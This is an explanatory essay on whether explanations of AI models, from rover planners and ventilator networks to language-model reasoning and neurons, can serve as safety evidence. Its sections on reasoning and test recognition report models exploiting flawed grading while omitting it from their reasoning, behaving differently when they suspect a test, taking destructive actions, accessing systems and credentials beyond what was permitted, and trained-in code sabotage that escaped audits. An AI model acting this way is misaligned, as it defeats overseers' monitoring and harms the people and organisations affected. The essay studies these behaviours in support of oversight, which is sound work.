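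People who were shown the model's internals did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, so persuasion probably doesn't explain why they were worse at correcting its mistake on an apartment with an odd layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted them from the layout. In a later experiment, a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms removed the disadvantage. There was also no disadvantage when people recorded their own estimates before seeing the model. A clinician deciding about extubation could also record a judgment first, but someone supervising a moving machine may not have time.

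### Operators with little time

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design for robots whose users and inspectors need explanations. The example is a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste and measures radiation at set points. A planning program chooses its route using explicit beliefs, goals and rules, while neural networks do narrower jobs such as recognising objects. The rover's software records which belief led to which plan, so it can give the actual reason for a decision.

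If a rover goes to waypoint C instead of B and the operator asks why, the software can report that the sensors detected an obstacle on the way to B and that the rules forbid collisions. This explains what the rover did, but the operator still has to work out what it will do next time.

An inspector might instead ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X. The software would do a dry run, in which the planner considers the instruction without moving the rover, and report that X is too close to a waste drum on the map. This explanation is also a prediction of what the rover would do if told to go to X, since the same program would handle the real instruction.

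The planner already holds the rover's current goal, so a screen could show the next waypoint before the rover moves, though Luckcuck and colleagues do not work through an example of a planned action.

| What the software explains | Use to someone with ten seconds | Use to someone with more time |
|---|---|---|
| Planned action: "Going to C" | Stop the rover if C is unsafe | An engineer can compare announced moves with actual ones |
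| Inaction: X is too close to a drum | Avoid repeating the instruction | An inspector can test the safety rules before use |
| Past action: the rover avoided an obstacle | Very little, as the rover has already moved | An investigator can trace the decision back to a sensor reading |

A dry run tests one instruction against the planner's current beliefs. If the map shows a drum in the wrong place, the planner can apply its rule correctly and still approve a dangerous route. Engineers can also use a program called a model checker to prove that the planner's decisions always satisfy a stated rule. Neither method explains why a neural network reported an obstacle. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest showing the operator a picture of the supposed obstacle, which at least lets them check it. Their paper describes a vision for future systems and does not test the design with users.

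Suppose someone has ten seconds to intervene. If they take three seconds to notice a warning and two to press the stop button, and the machine takes one to halt, four seconds are left for reading an explanation. At four words a second, they can read 16 words. The paper's sample explanation of the rover's detour has 26. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore recommend giving less detail in an emergency.

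A list of scores for 25 inputs would not fit either, and provable explanations like those in *FAME* take too long even to compute. Engineers can wait for them and run the follow-up tests needed to check whether an explanation is right.

An operator can use a display of the machine's next action, a picture to check or a warning that the situation is unusual. A confidence score is also quick to read, but it helps only if it tends to be lower when the system is wrong. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which explanations of individual outputs did not significantly improve people's performance compared with confidence scores alone.

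Warnings have a similar weakness. In the apartment experiment, the researchers knew which apartments were unusual and wrote the warnings themselves. A working system would need a detector for unusual situations, which could miss situations its designers had not imagined. If it gave too many false alarms, operators might start to ignore it.

Investigators of the Tempe crash later learned a great deal from the system's changing labels and discarded positions, but no driver could have made sense of them in the few seconds before impact. A loud alarm for an unidentified object ahead might have made the operator look up from her phone.

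## What can explanations of language models and agents tell us about their future behaviour?

Uber's engineers built their software for one task and could list every label it could give an object, but a general-purpose language model has no fixed task and no such list. A hospital might use the same model to summarise patients' notes and repair its booking software. The input can be any text up to a maximum length, which the model processes as tokens (words or parts of words). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible inputs of 20 tokens, so nobody could search them all for the worst case, which Wei and colleagues were able to do with decision trees.

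A model's behaviour also varies with the wording of the prompt and can change with further training, as Lee and colleagues point out. Tools add to the problem because they let the model act. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop of observing its surroundings, reasoning about what to do, acting through a tool and updating its memory. Each round depends on the results of the last, so errors can build up. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only about a 60% chance of getting through 50 steps without an error ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$).

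Al-Refai and colleagues also distinguish stories that merely rationalise an outcome from explanations that people can test. For a language model, the explanation might be the model's own account of its answer, the reasoning it writes before answering, or an analysis of its internal computation. Any of these can support a forecast of the model's behaviour, but only if it implies something about cases nobody has tried.

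### The model's own account

People can ask a language model why it gave an answer, but the model generates its explanation like any other text, one token at a time, and nothing forces that explanation to match the computation behind the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a mismatch in simple arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one estimating the approximate sum and the other determining that it must end in 5. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described adding the units and carrying the one. The method it described and the method it used would probably fail on different sums, so someone who believed the explanation might expect errors on the wrong sums.

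Testers can check a model's explanation by changing the input and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Suppose an assistant recommends a low dose of a drug and gives the patient's poor kidney function as the reason. A tester changes the kidney result to normal, keeps everything else the same and asks again. If the assistant now recommends the usual dose, the explanation has passed one test. If it still recommends the low dose, either kidney function was not the reason or something else, such as the patient's age, would have been enough by itself. The tester can then change the age too.

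Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this kind of test on a large scale, with 18 models and about 7,000 altered cases from health, business and ethics. They measured how much a model's account helped an observer to predict its answer to the altered case:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

Here $a_0$ is the observer's accuracy without the account and $a_1$ is the accuracy with it. If an account raises accuracy from 70% to 76%, it removes 6 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 20%. Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across models. A model's own account helped more than an account by another model, even a stronger one, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

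This is the best evidence that self-explanations help with prediction, though in Hong and Roth's experiment they helped other language models far more than they helped people. Mayne and colleagues also judged 5% to 15% of the explanations to be badly misleading. At that rate, an assistant that explains 1,000 recommendations a day would give 50 to 150 badly misleading explanations, and users could not easily tell which ones to distrust.

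### Written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are more promising as an explanation than an account written after the answer, because the model can use earlier steps to work out later ones. But they may still omit the factors that determined the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. If the model switched to that option when given the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch, so they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and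 DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

Researchers trained models on questions with a flaw in the marking that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six versions of the experiment their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time. In those five versions, someone who read only the reasoning would have had almost no warning that the models would choose wrong answers whenever the marking rewarded it.

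Later models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave similar hints to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which acknowledged them at rates from about 40% to about 90%. In a companion paper, Young used three methods to judge whether each text in the same set acknowledged a hint. The overall rate ranged from 70% to 83% depending on the method, so small differences between studies mean little.

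Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to a limited group of customers in April. Anthropic has "little confidence" that any leading model's reasoning text gives a complete and accurate picture of how it reasons. It argues only that, on problems that take many steps, each building on the last, the model has to write legibly about a topic to benefit from written steps about it. Any reasoning it leaves out has to fit into a single pass through the network, which limits how sophisticated that reasoning can be.

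Two results support this claim. Mythos Preview can solve much longer mathematics problems with written reasoning than without it. When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning with a paraphrase, its performance on mathematics did not drop, so the model was apparently relying on the ordinary meaning of the text. The claim also fits the hint experiments, because copying an answer from a hint takes so little reasoning that a model can do it without writing anything down.

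The evidence comes mostly from mathematics and programming, and Anthropic has not run these tests on most of the tasks that concern it. A technical error also let the software that scores the model during training see its reasoning in 8% of training episodes. Training may therefore have rewarded reasoning that looked good, and Anthropic does not know whether this had a significant effect. Undesirable behaviour may also become harder to notice. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran on leading models before their release. Many of the properties that help people notice when an agent does something undesirable are weakening, some of them faster than the institute expected.

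Written reasoning is most useful for predicting an agent's next action. If an agent writes that it will delete the old backups to free disk space, an operator who reads this in time can stop it. If the agent doesn't mention the backups, that is much weaker evidence that it will leave them alone, because deleting them may be a single easy step that requires no written reasoning. The reasoning also concerns the current task, so it gives little indication of how the agent would handle a different request next month.

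### Features and neurons

Researchers with access to a model's weights can study its computation directly. A language model passes a long list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds something to the list. Much of the addition comes from units called neurons:

$$h' = h + \sum_i a_i\, w_i$$

Here $h$ is the list before the neurons act and $h'$ is the list afterwards. Each neuron $i$ adds a fixed pattern $w_i$ to the list, scaled by its activation $a_i$, which depends on the text.

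A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to something people can name, such as legal language or the state of Texas. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the first one's activity:

1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record $h$ at one layer.
2. They train the autoencoder to rebuild each recording from as few patterns as possible, chosen from a large dictionary.
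3. They collect the passages in which a pattern is most active and label it accordingly.
4. They strengthen, remove or replace the pattern while the model is running and see whether the output changes as the label implies.

In a common version of step 2, the autoencoder minimises

$$\Big\lVert h - \sum_j f_j d_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j \lvert f_j \rvert$$

where $d_j$ is a pattern in the dictionary and $f_j$ is the amount of it in this recording. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding $h$, and the second penalises using many patterns, with $\lambda$ setting the balance between them.

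After step 3, the label might describe something that accompanies the computation without affecting it. Step 4 tests whether the feature has an effect. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reported in 2023 that artificially activating a feature changes a model's behaviour in predictable ways. Lindsey and colleagues later applied such a test after asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model appeared to work out "Texas" first and then "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

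The observer in Bellot and colleagues' theorem needed this kind of knowledge. Someone who knows that the model works out the state first can predict its answer for a new city, or its answer when it places a city in the wrong state. But the experiment recovered only one chain of reasoning, and the theorem's observer needed to know the agent's beliefs about causes in the new setting. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts left out much of the computation.

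Dictionaries of features are also incomplete. In 2024, Anthropic built one with 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

Researchers turned to these dictionaries because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged that view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, finding that they could trace a computation using no more neurons than autoencoder features. They also found small groups of neurons that handled the step from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by adjusting them.

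In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The essay calls this a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* but also weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

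In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion by examining both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B activates on two otherwise unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

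Researchers tested their findings by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, even though most of them represented something related to the fact. So if switching off one neuron changes nothing, a tester can't conclude that the neuron played no part, because others may have compensated for it.

### How much of the behaviour these findings cover

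Cammarata's 90% is a share of neuron poles, so it does not mean that anyone can predict 90% of what the model does. The model's behaviour depends on how its neurons act together and on the attention layers, which move information between parts of the text.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, measured how many neurons matter at a time in a model that sends each token through a few of its many specialised parts. For each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected parts and set the others to zero. The model's next-token prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

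An average this small can still hide a serious change. Suppose the discarded neurons matter for one token in 10,000, and removing them makes the loss on those tokens ten times as large. The average loss would rise by only 0.09%, even if those tokens were the ones in which a medical assistant warned of a drug allergy.

The result also comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest model needed about 20 times as many neurons. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, an auditor has to work out the combined effect of far more of them in a large model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that outsiders cannot tell whether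 the methods work on commercial models whose designs are secret, though it seems likely that at least some of the findings carry over.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that sparse autoencoders, and even methods that intervene on a network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against a specific alternative and state how uncertain it is. An explanation is therefore more convincing if changing the feature it identifies produces the expected answer and changing a random pattern by the same amount does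 not.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons for practical safety work. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but changing them altered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped auditors find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models.

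Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, then check that it fails questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and they used neurons to help show how. A developer who looked inside the model could therefore see that the knowledge might come back, which they would not expect from the low test scores alone.

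### When a model recognises a test

Tests predict less if a model behaves differently when it recognises one. A model recognises a test, in this sense, if its text or internal activity represents the situation as a test. Suppose it misbehaves in a share $r_1$ of the situations that it treats as tests and a share $r_0$ of those that it does not. If it treats a share $s$ of the test scenarios as tests, testers will measure a rate of

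$$s\,r_1 + (1-s)\,r_0$$

In real use the model seldom has reason to suspect a test, so its rate of misbehaviour is close to $r_0$. If $s$ is 96%, $r_1$ is zero and $r_0$ is 5%, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.2% of scenarios, and users will see it at about 25 times that rate.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, 96% of the time. By the rule of three, 1,000 such scenarios without misbehaviour would normally put the upper limit on the misbehaviour rate at 0.3%. But at that 96% rate, only 40 of the scenarios would show how the model acts when it does not suspect a test, and the limit for those is 3/40, or 7.5%. This reading is pessimistic, because a model may consider that it is in a test and still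 act as it otherwise would.

When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it tried to measure whether recognising a test affected the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews the transcript of each test, and a second AI system scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal evidence connects the model's recognition of the test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

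cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the recognition changed the model's choices, or by how much. Without this, nobody can correct the test results for it. In one of Anthropic's tests, reported by Help Net Security in November 2026, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of scenarios, while the earlier Mythos 5 had done so in 39%. Better training could account for this drop, but so could more frequent recognition of tests. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's suspicion makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The uncertainty extends to the public version, since, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

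Researchers can use internal analysis to estimate $r_0$. In tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test and ran the scenarios again. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse, but its rates of deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This is mildly reassuring about the most serious behaviours. However, Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that behaved well only in tests, and it did not use the method in its most realistic scenarios.

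A model that wrongly believes it is being tested can also be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. A model that treats everything in a simulation as harmless could do more damage when it thinks it is in one than when it thinks the situation is real, so recognising a test doesn't always make a model's behaviour look safer than it is.

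### Internal evidence in published risk assessments

Developers have begun to cite evidence from models' internals when they assess the risk that a model will act harmfully on its own. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it relied mainly on its own staff's monitored use of the model for real work, because real work contains no test for the model to recognise. It said it was "further reassured" by limited investigation of its recent models' internals. It concluded that the risk was very low, though higher than for earlier models.

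That order of priority is sensible, but everyday work rarely includes the extreme or hostile situations in which a rare failure might appear. Anthropic relied on two other sources of evidence for those situations: deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and the experiment that suppressed the model's recognition of tests. Internal evidence therefore mattered most where there was least experience of real use.

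When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 in June, it reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its internal analysis indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. This explanation is useful because it suggests that telling the model such actions are wrong may not stop them, but it concerned behaviour that testers had already seen.

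Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk from the company's models of summer 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

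The rating for Mythos 5.2 remained "low" in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating, but calls close decisions about these risk categories "a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data without saying which results would have changed its decision. Internal evidence has the same problem, since the April assessment shows that the experiment on test recognition reassured Anthropic, but not how large an effect would have been alarming.

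Anthropic has also tested its auditing methods on models that researchers had trained to misbehave. The auditors caught the models in every earlier exercise but missed the most recent one, which introduced faults into code only under conditions that the audit did not reproduce. Anthropic's monitoring of models in use did detect the faults. The company points out that the conditions did not arise in its own work at the time either, but that a new tool could make them arise. A hospital that connects a language model to its booking software may be adding such a tool, and neither the audit nor the record of past use would cover how the model behaves with it.

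## Which claims in a safety case can a post-hoc explanation support?

An explanation becomes evidence in a safety case only when someone links it to a particular claim. Jia and colleagues did this for the ventilator model, when few others had tried to work out where each kind of explanation belongs in a safety argument.

### The ventilator study

For *Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jia, Kaul and colleagues (2021) started with 8,860 admissions to one Boston hospital in which the patient was ventilated through a tube. They excluded children and patients who died in hospital, which left 7,328. They then dropped 4,643 admissions because the record lacked one of the 25 inputs or contained an obvious error, 249 because the tube had to go back in within 48 hours, and 137 because ventilation lasted less than eight hours. That left 2,299 admissions,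 of which they used 1,839 for training, 229 for tuning and 231 for the final test.

The network was 86% accurate, or wrong about one time in seven, on a test that excluded patients whose extubation had failed and patients who had died. These exclusions matter for safety because those were the patients for whom the decision had gone worst.

In the 2022 study, Jia and colleagues compared six types of model. A convolutional neural network had an AUROC of 0.923, against 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. In the safety argument, these scores support the claims that the network performs adequately and that its makers had good reason to give up a readable model. The second claim is weaker because Jia and colleagues did not test an additive model like the one that matched the best opaque models on the pneumonia data. The alternatives' scores also seem to depend heavily on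 how those models are set up. A support vector machine scored 0.61 in the earlier paper and 0.826 in this one.

The first explanation method helped them decide whether to train on patients whose extubation had failed. They trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test case on which the two disagreed. The patient needed to stay on the ventilator, and only the network trained without the failures gave that advice. To find the training records responsible, they used influence functions, which estimate how the error on a test case would change if one training record counted slightly more:

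$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat{\theta})^{T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat{\theta})$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\hat{\theta}$ the trained weights. The gradient on the right gives the direction in which record $z$ pulls the weights. $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, converts that pull into a change in the weights, and the gradient on the left converts the change into an effect on the test case. A positive result means the record made the prediction worse.

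Three of the 15 most harmful records came from patients whose extubation had failed, so the team excluded such patients. This finding only weakly supports the claim that the choice of trained model respects the safety requirement. Failed extubations made up about a tenth of the otherwise eligible admissions, so one or two would probably appear among any 15 records, and the analysis covered only one test case. The clinical reason for the exclusion, that these patients may have come off the ventilator too early, is more convincing.

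The evidence for the claim that the network relies on clinically valid factors came from DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares the network's activity on a patient with its activity on a reference input. Averaged over the dataset, the sedation level, the oxygen setting, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures scored highest. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. Clinicians found the ranking sensible, and several of the top factors appear in a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators.

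The reference input combined the lowest value of every input in the data. According to the earlier paper by Jia and colleagues, the network's output for it was 0.13, which means "ready for extubation", even though the lowest sedation score means the deepest sedation. This does not prove that the network is dangerous, because no real patient has the lowest value of everything at once. But a reviewer would still want to know whether the network ever advises extubation for a realistic patient who is deeply sedated. Running the network on such patients would at least begin to answer that question, which a ranking with sedation at the top doesn't do.

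The last method produced counterfactuals as evidence of robustness. The network advised keeping a 78-year-old woman on the ventilator, with an output of 0.93, and the software found three altered versions of her record that reversed the advice. Each version changed at least five inputs, which Jia and colleagues take as a sign of robustness for this patient, though they say one patient is not enough. Even for her, perhaps three changes or fewer would have been enough. All three versions changed the ventilator's mode, lowered one airway pressure and added a successful breathing trial, and some of the other changes were tiny. When the team had earlier reversed one such change, in the oxygen pressure of the blood, the output moved only from 0.168 to 0.169.

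Overall, they concluded that explanation methods are valuable for assuring safety but not sufficient. They saw no role for explanations in showing that the software was built correctly, and they expected that a hospital would often need clinical trials before using such a model.

### Claim by claim

Most safety cases for a trained model need some version of the six claims below.

| Claim | Role of a post-hoc explanation | Other evidence needed |
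|---|---|---|
| The requirements are right | Supporting | Hazard analysis and expert judgement |
| The data are suitable | Supporting | Records of where the data came from and who is missing |
| The model learned relevant relations | Main | Tests that change the model's inputs |
| The failure rate is low enough | None | Failures counted in representative conditions |
| Operators can intervene | None by itself | Timed trials with operators |
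| Incidents can be investigated | Supporting | Logs, saved inputs and saved versions of the model |

An explanation describes a model but doesn't state what people need from it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians knew that sudden changes in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can harm patients. Engineers counted how often their model recommended such changes and found that it did so in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for the clinicians. After they added a penalty to the training, the figure fell to 8%. The requirement came from medical knowledge, and the engineers found the fault by counting outputs, so nobody needed an explanation of the model. Explanations can still reveal a requirement that everyone forgot to write down, as the asthma rule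 did.

Explanations can also expose symptoms of bad data, such as mislabelled records that strongly influence the model, but they don't show who is missing from the data. No attribution for the ventilator network would have led a reviewer to the 4,643 admissions that its developers dropped for missing or faulty entries, although a hospital using the model will see patients with records like these every day.

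Explanations give the most support to the third claim. Accuracy on test data can't expose a shortcut like the asthma pattern, so someone has to look at what the model uses. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, accept only explanations of the model's actual processing as a basis for assurance. Some systems instead generate the reasons a person might give for an output, which are easy to read but do not reflect that processing. In practice, assessors need follow-up tests to establish which kind of explanation they have.

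An explanation provides no evidence about the failure rate because it isn't a trial. Salay and Czarnecki's review of the software methods in ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronic systems in cars, fits this division between explanations and trials. They asked which methods would still work if nobody could interpret the software but a specification existed. Weighted by how strongly the standard recommends each method, about 97% of the testing methods would still work, but only 26% of the verification methods would, because many of those, such as inspections and walkthroughs, require people to understand the software. Opacity therefore prevents most checks that involve reading the software but hardly affects checks that involve running it.

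An explanation on an operator's screen is part of the system under assessment. Testing whether it helps operators intervene requires trials with them under realistic time pressure. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, argue that a driver who has to take over from a car needs to know what is happening, why the system is handing over and what can be done. The driver does not need to know the model's internal logic, and knowing it could slow them down. They think a doctor reviewing a proposed diagnosis, however, does need to know the reasons for it.

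After an accident, investigators can produce new explanations if someone saved the input and the exact version of the model. According to Delseny and colleagues, the value of an explanation then depends on whether it identifies both the root cause and the extent of the fault, which is harder to establish. To support a claim that its explanations can do this, a maker could plant a fault in a copy of the model and see whether investigators find it from the records the system normally keeps.

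### Two hospitals

Suppose a hospital tests a ventilator model on 3,000 independent patients and the model never gives dangerous advice. By the rule of three, the rate of dangerous advice is below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. A second hospital wants to rely on this figure.

The makers run an attribution method and notice from a high score that the model seems to respond to whether the record contains a breathing-trial result, regardless of what the result was. At the first hospital, staff enter a result only after a senior doctor has judged the patient nearly ready for extubation, so the entry is a good sign of readiness. To check, the makers take 200 records of patients who were not ready, add an entry to each and change nothing else. The model now advises extubation in 140 of them.

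At the second hospital, nurses carry out the trial every morning and record it for everyone. Suppose that 20% of its patients have an entry and are not ready. There were no such patients among the 3,000, so the test provides no information about them. If the rate for everyone else is at most 1 in 1,000, the most that the test data can establish for the second hospital is

$$0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 1 \approx 0.2$$

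or one dangerous recommendation in five. The follow-up test suggests a figure not far below that. If the altered records resemble real patients, the model will give dangerous advice to about 70% of the 20%, which is 14% of all patients. The original limit remains valid at the first hospital for as long as its staff keep their habit.

Here the explanation helped in a way that another 3,000 tests at the first hospital could not have, by identifying an input to change. But the 140 altered records are much better evidence than the attribution that led to them.

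Suppose instead that the attributions show high scores for sedation and oxygen and nothing odd. This does not lower the limit of 1 in 1,000 on the rate, because the limit depends on how many patients the hospital tested, and the attributions add no patients. Nor does it justify applying the limit to the second hospital, because the two hospitals would have to be alike in every way that affects the model, including ways that the attribution method may have missed.

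### Finding faults and ruling them out

The two versions of this story fit a common view that explanations are better at exposing faults than at proving their absence. A little arithmetic shows when that is true. Assume there is a 20% chance that a model relies on some local habit. Assume also that the attribution method raises an alarm for 60% of models with such a fault and, wrongly, for 10% of models without one. After an alarm, the chance of a fault is

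$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 60\%$$

and after a clean result it is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.9} = 10\%$$

A clean result therefore halves the chance of a fault, to 10%. But if that fault is as bad as the one above, which led to dangerous advice 14% of the time, the expected rate of dangerous advice is still 1.4%, or 14 times the first hospital's limit.

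An alarm also identifies a suspected problem that a follow-up test can confirm or rule out within an afternoon, whereas a clean result gives the tester nothing to follow up.

The common view does not always hold. If the method caught 99% of such faults, a clean result would reduce the chance that one is present to about 0.3%, and an assessor could reasonably rely on it. But makers seldom know their method's detection rate for the faults that matter. They can't work it out from the well-known successes, because nobody can count the faults that explanations missed. Readable models are another exception. If a weighted sum gives the breathing-trial entry a weight of zero, the model does not use that entry. Provable explanations can also rule out an influence within their stated range.

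Edsger Dijkstra made a similar point about software testing, which he said can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. If n independent random tests produce no failures, however, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound of 3/n on the failure rate, and post-hoc explanations have no equivalent rule.

### Four positions on explanation evidence

Published frameworks differ in how much weight they give to explanations. Delseny and colleagues, a working group with members from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railways, are the most cautious. They accept that a precise and correct explanation would give a certification authority confidence, but say that nobody can guarantee such an explanation and that methods for showing one to be correct are still lacking. They leave open how far certification needs explainability at all. Their white paper dates from 2021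 and covers only models that stop learning before use, but the lack of a way to prove explanations correct is still the central problem.

Explanation is a small part of the York framework, from Habli and colleagues. The framework's top level is an ethical argument about who benefits from a system and who bears the risk. Below that are an argument about the whole system and arguments about the individual models. Explainability appears in the ethical argument, as an aspect of transparency, and again among the claims about a model trained for a specific purpose, alongside accuracy, robustness and data quality. If the explanation evidence were worthless, much of the safety case would still stand. Three people worked on both the framework and the ventilator study, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Habli and colleagues concede that there is little robust evidence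 that safety cases improve safety.

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) goes furthest. Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, proposes adding explanations at five points in the paperwork that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) already requires for health software, from the hazard log to monitoring after release. The proposal is not NHS policy, and nobody has tried it in a working hospital. Gigiu calls explanations "corroborative rather than conclusive" but also describes them as core safety evidence, which is hard to reconcile.

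In Gigiu's simulated example, attributions for a sepsis warning system show that it relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and makes little use of breathing rate and lactate, a substance in the blood that rises in severe illness. The safety officer logs the hazard that the system may miss unusual cases of sepsis. After retraining, the attributions look more balanced, and they go into the safety case as evidence of validation. Using attributions to identify the hazard is reasonable, but they don't show that the retrained model misses fewer unusual cases. A test on such patients would show whether it does, and the attributions could then help explain any improvement.

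SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, addressed the problem through system design. Its partners worked on cars, trains and spacecraft, and combined explanation methods with architectures in which other components supervise the network while it runs. This seems the most promising use of explanations in machines that act quickly, because the safety case depends on the supervising components rather than on a person agreeing with a heat map, though those components need evidence of their own.

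### Defeaters for explanation evidence

An assessor who finds an explanation in a safety case should raise the following doubts.

| Defeater | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| The explanation does not depend on what the model learned | Randomise the weights and check that the explanation changes, though passing this check proves little |
| It does not describe the model's real processing | Change the inputs it names, change others by the same amount, and compare the effects |
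| Another run or another method gives a different result | Fix the method and settings in advance, and report the spread over repeated runs |
| The reference input is unrealistic | Repeat the analysis with several plausible references |
| An average hides a group of patients or a type of road | Produce separate explanations for each group and for known errors |
| The makers picked the examples | Let the assessor draw them at random |
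| The method misses faults of this kind | Plant such faults in copies of the model and count how many reviewers find |
| Reviewers saw what they expected to see | Have them write down the factors they expect first, and mix in explanations of a faulty model |
| The model has changed since | Tie each explanation to a version of the model, and repeat it after every update |

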